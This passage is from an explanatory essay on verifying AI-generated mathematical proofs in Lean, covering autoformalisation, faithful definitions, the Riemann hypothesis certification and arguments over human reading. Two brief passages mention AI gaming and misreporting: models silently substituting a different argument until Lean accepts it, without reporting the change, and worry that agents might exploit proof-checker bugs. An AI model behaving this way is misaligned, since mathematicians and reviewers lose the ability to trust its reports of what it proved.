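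3. The first copy translates the accepted proof into Lean.
4. A person checks that the premises and conclusion in Lean match those of the original theorem.
5. Lean checks the formal proof.

If neither the person nor Lean makes a mistake, the formal proof establishes the intended theorem, even if both copies of GPT-5 hallucinated. The written proof from step 1 could still be wrong.

Le Duc and Liberti had not yet shown that the protocol worked when they described it. They reported proofs for five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and for almost a third of 66 open conjectures. But they warned readers not to treat any of these proofs as correct yet, because the formalisation, partly done by people, was taking much longer than expected.

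Newer systems have automated most of that work. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code for a formal proof of a difficult theorem in quantum complexity theory. An author of the original theorem and the project team then audited the main statement and every definition it depends on.

The definitions matter as much as the visible premises and conclusion. Suppose a file defined a channel's capacity as the mutual information for one input distribution instead of the maximum over all of them. If that distribution were the unbalanced input from the earlier example, Lean would accept a proof that a binary symmetric channel with crossover probability 0.1 has a capacity of 0.211 bits. The correct value is 0.531 bits, but the theorem would look normal.

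Nobody has to check the lemmas inside the proof. Mickus and Petkevičius explain that a proved lemma, however odd, cannot make a faithful main theorem false. This can greatly reduce the work. For the main theorem of a project on Brownian motion, *LeanReviewBench* reports that one tool selected 14 of the theorem's 227 dependencies for people to verify. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) links each condition of a Lean theorem to the matching phrase in the paper, so its author can confirm each one without reading Lean proofs.

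Some statements are still very long. According to Buzzard, formally stating the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups, and considers a Lean proof the best evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition could leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But if the theorem states only that every finite simple group is on the list, an entry that doesn't belong there would not prevent a proof.

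### A valid Lean proof can accompany a faulty written proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a Lean proof can use a different argument from the text it is supposed to verify. Their simplest example is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 whenever x is at least −1. The written proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression is 1 but the product is −1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof, which verifies the theorem but leaves the error in the written proof.

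They then examined OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution to an auxiliary equation using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean lemma needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The paper and the Lean proof also use different formulas and methods to bound a term involving pressure.

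Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. These mismatches also do not cast doubt on the formal theorem, because Lean accepted a proof that does not need the stronger bound. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's bound with m + 4 derivatives has to check the written argument rather than rely on the Lean code.

Such mismatches arise because a model usually keeps revising its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. If a written step is false, the model has to find another way to prove the result, and nothing requires it to report the change. Even if the Lean proof were translated back into prose, someone would still have to compare the new text with both the code and the original argument.

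Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program, so none can translate every possible text perfectly. People can still confirm that a particular theorem or proof has been translated faithfully.

### Who checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis?

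On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, written with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that did not contain the argument, so nobody could check the proof by reading a conventional paper.

In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½. The condition that s is not 1 is included because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there.

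The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) within a day, using the four criteria from Buzzard's post. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published detailed results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

| Question | Who or what checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted Mathlib's version | Yes |
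| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people, including Sutherland, who compiled all 175,187 files | Yes, with no errors |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two programs that compared it with Mathlib's version | Yes, exactly |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers | Yes |
| Does it rest on extra assumptions? | Sutherland, using Lean's list of axioms | No, only the three standard axioms |

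When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a personal machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to provide a much larger one. Once a proof is compiled and exported, checking it can be quick. The checker con-leche checked the Riemann proof in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic, whose model helped write the proof, but other people repeated them independently.

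Using several checkers reduces the reliance on any one of them being free of bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in 2026 of newly discovered bugs in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, and some people worried that AI agents might exploit such bugs instead of proving theorems. Breitner had not seen an agent do so unless asked to, but wrote the checker con-leche as a safeguard. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof.

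This is the best argument so far for not reading every step. Nobody read the 17 million lines before the certification, yet there is no serious reason to doubt the theorem. People had made the most important judgements when they chose Mathlib's definitions, before anyone had a proof that might bias them.

### Do people need to read proofs?

Woodruff and colleagues see formal verification as a way to solve the problem of hallucinated steps, and history supports this view well. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres. As Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a panel of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were only "99% certain". Hales then led a project that produced a complete formal proof in about 20 work-years, whereas Anthropic's system formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

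Formalisation also finds errors that readers miss or do not look for. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had written a long proof that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer doubted the proof without identifying an error and suggested formalising it. While doing so with AI agents, Fukui found that the proof depended on a claim the manuscript never proved. *PaperFormalizer* refuted two of the 29 results in a paper by its own developers, although neither was a main result. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes a mathematician's use of Lean to improve research papers and gives instructions for others with access to a leading AI model.

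DeMillo and Lipton (2026) make the case for human reading in *The Industrialization of Noise*. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising, simplifying and reusing its proof. They now object to OpenAI's October release on three grounds: the formal definitions may be wrong, the checking software may have bugs, and a proof that nobody can read is of little use even if it is correct.

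They illustrate how hard definitions can be with Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which states that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a shape like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the formula covers. The example is a good argument for reading definitions carefully, but Lean would have helped here, because it would have rejected any proof of the formula if the formal definition had included the hollow cube.

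DeMillo and Lipton's second objection also has some support. They report that in 2026 Lean accepted several invalid AI-generated proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and that an independent checker also missed the errors. Checkers that have been proved correct make this much less likely, though people still have to trust those proofs and the computers that run the checkers. DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that formal provers will never fully verify a truly interesting theorem. The Riemann hypothesis proof, which their paper does not discuss, is a clear counterexample.

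Their third objection is the strongest, because it would still hold if every formal proof were correct. Mathematicians read proofs to learn methods they can use elsewhere, and they learn none from being told that a proof has been verified. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to present one result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, where someone would have to explain the argument and answer questions. The Riemann proof might well have failed that test when it was released. According to Fukui, Alpöge released only Lean code partly because Alpöge had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument.

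Fukui takes a position between these two, arguing that people should judge the formal statement before the proof and work to understand the argument afterwards, but can leave checking the steps to the kernel. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) similarly suggests that people could use the time saved on checking steps to judge whether a result is significant and its proof insightful. Relying on the kernel for the steps seems right for deciding whether a theorem is true, but it is less satisfactory for a journal that publishes a written proof, since Lean may have verified a different proof.

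A formal proof can also be a starting point for understanding, so DeMillo and Lipton are too dismissive when they say it provides a single bit of information. Within five days of Alpöge's release, a rewritten version had cut the 17 million lines to about 113,000. Someone also wrote a 265-page guide to the argument, although it assumes 13 of the needed statements without proof. AI agents wrote a part-by-part commentary on the shorter version, but no human had refereed the commentary by the time of Fukui's paper. According to Fukui, mathematicians had not yet read and absorbed the argument. They could already use the Riemann hypothesis in other proofs, but they would need to understand the proof's method before adapting it to another problem.
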